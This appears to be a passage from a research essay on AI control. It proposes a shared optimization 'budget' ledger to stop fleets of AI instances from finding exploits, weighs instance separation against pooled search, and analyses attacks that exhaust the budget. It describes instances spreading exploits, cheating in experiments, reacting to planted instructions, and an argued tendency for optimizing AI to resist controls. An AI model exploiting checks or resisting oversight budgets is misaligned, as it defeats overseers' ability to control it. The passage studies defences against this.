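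These were honest mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about exploits. Still, agreement among a thousand copies that a plan is safe may give a budget holder little more evidence than one copy's judgment. When the model used failures identified by outside graders to improve the human-written checking instructions, scores on new banking, law and consulting tasks rose by another 6.8 points. Among other things, it learned not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because it matched the answer from all ten attempts.

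### Keeping instances apart

If instances can't share their findings, an exploit stays with the instance that found it, but so does a useful discovery. Sharing raised the chance of finding the earlier three-step exploit from 1 in 6,000 to 99.7 percent, and the numbers would be the same for a three-step proof. Instances that can't share also repeat work. If a useful method takes 100 hours to find and a thousand instances need it, they would spend 100,000 hours finding it separately.

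No one seems to have directly measured how much a working fleet would lose from full separation. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study, where comparing ten attempts and revising the best one raised Opus 4.8's average score on five benchmarks from 49.6 to 56.1. But in Dylan and colleagues' household tasks, a team did hardly better than a single agent, so the loss probably depends heavily on the work.

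A fleet might keep much of that 6.5-point gain without letting its instances communicate. The ten attempts in the study ran separately, and only the reviewer saw them all. If the reviewer releases the finished work and sends nothing back to the instances, they can't learn an exploit from one another. But choosing among the attempts is still a pooled search, so the ledger should count all ten.

Complete separation is hard to achieve. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that a separate privacy budget for each advertiser is sound if every advertiser uses a completely separate stream of data and no shared limit ever blocks a request. They call these conditions "almost certainly unattainable in practice". Similarly, AI instances can affect one another through the world even if they never communicate. Separation also does not stop instances from reacting the same way to the same planted instruction,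 and it would block the warnings that slowed cheating in Vaid's experiments.

Keeping instances separate is a sensible default when they serve unrelated customers, because they lose little by not sharing. Separation does the most harm in joint research, where instances need to build on each other's results. A shared budget is more useful there because it allows some sharing while limiting the total search.

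### When one user spends everybody's budget

A shared budget also lets one user block everyone else by using it up. In the ten-billion-decision example, the total budget is T/c, or 50 billion units, and the ledger deducts 1/q units for each decision. Ten billion decisions at q = 0.2 would exhaust the budget, but so would 50,000 decisions at q = 0.000001. If the ledger rejected any q below 0.1, a user would have to make at least five billion decisions to exhaust it.

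Tholoniat and colleagues simulated this kind of attack using real advertising data. The attacker controlled the ten busiest sites and 25 fake web domains. With a shared privacy budget and no quotas, the median error in honest advertisers' measurements rose from 5.2 to 48.5 percent. With well-chosen quotas, it was 5.5 percent. An attacker that knew exactly how much of each quota remained could still raise the error to 28.6 percent.

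Quota size also mattered. Very small quotas raised the median error to 14.0 percent even without an attack, while very large ones let it reach about 20 percent during one. A budget holder would therefore need to know roughly how much honest users require.

An attacker could also reserve budget and never use it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting unused reservations expire, though queries already made to the checker would still have to count.

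The instances may resist the budget. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization favors resistance to any control that restricts a system's autonomy, because the control blocks high-scoring behavior. A budget is such a control, which is another reason to keep the ledger where the instances can't access it.

Honest users can run out of budget too soon even without an attack. Chen's insurance scheme deducts the amount it reserves for an action, even if the resulting loss is smaller, so agents can lose permission to act before their real losses would require it. Chen accepts this in exchange for a reliable guarantee. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing ledger likewise rejected most orders during a simulated price alert.

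Competition could make the shortage worse. If the two battery companies shared a pool of 10,000 plans, each would have a reason to search early, before its rival used up the pool. Giving each company a fixed part of the pool would remove that reason.

The budget holder could also make running out less harmful by reserving one unit for each expected decision. In the ten-billion-decision fleet, that would leave 40 billion units for selection. If one user used all 40 billion, the other instances could still imitate trusted behavior at q = 1. They would lose the benefit of optimization, but a hospital or power company that relied on them could keep working.
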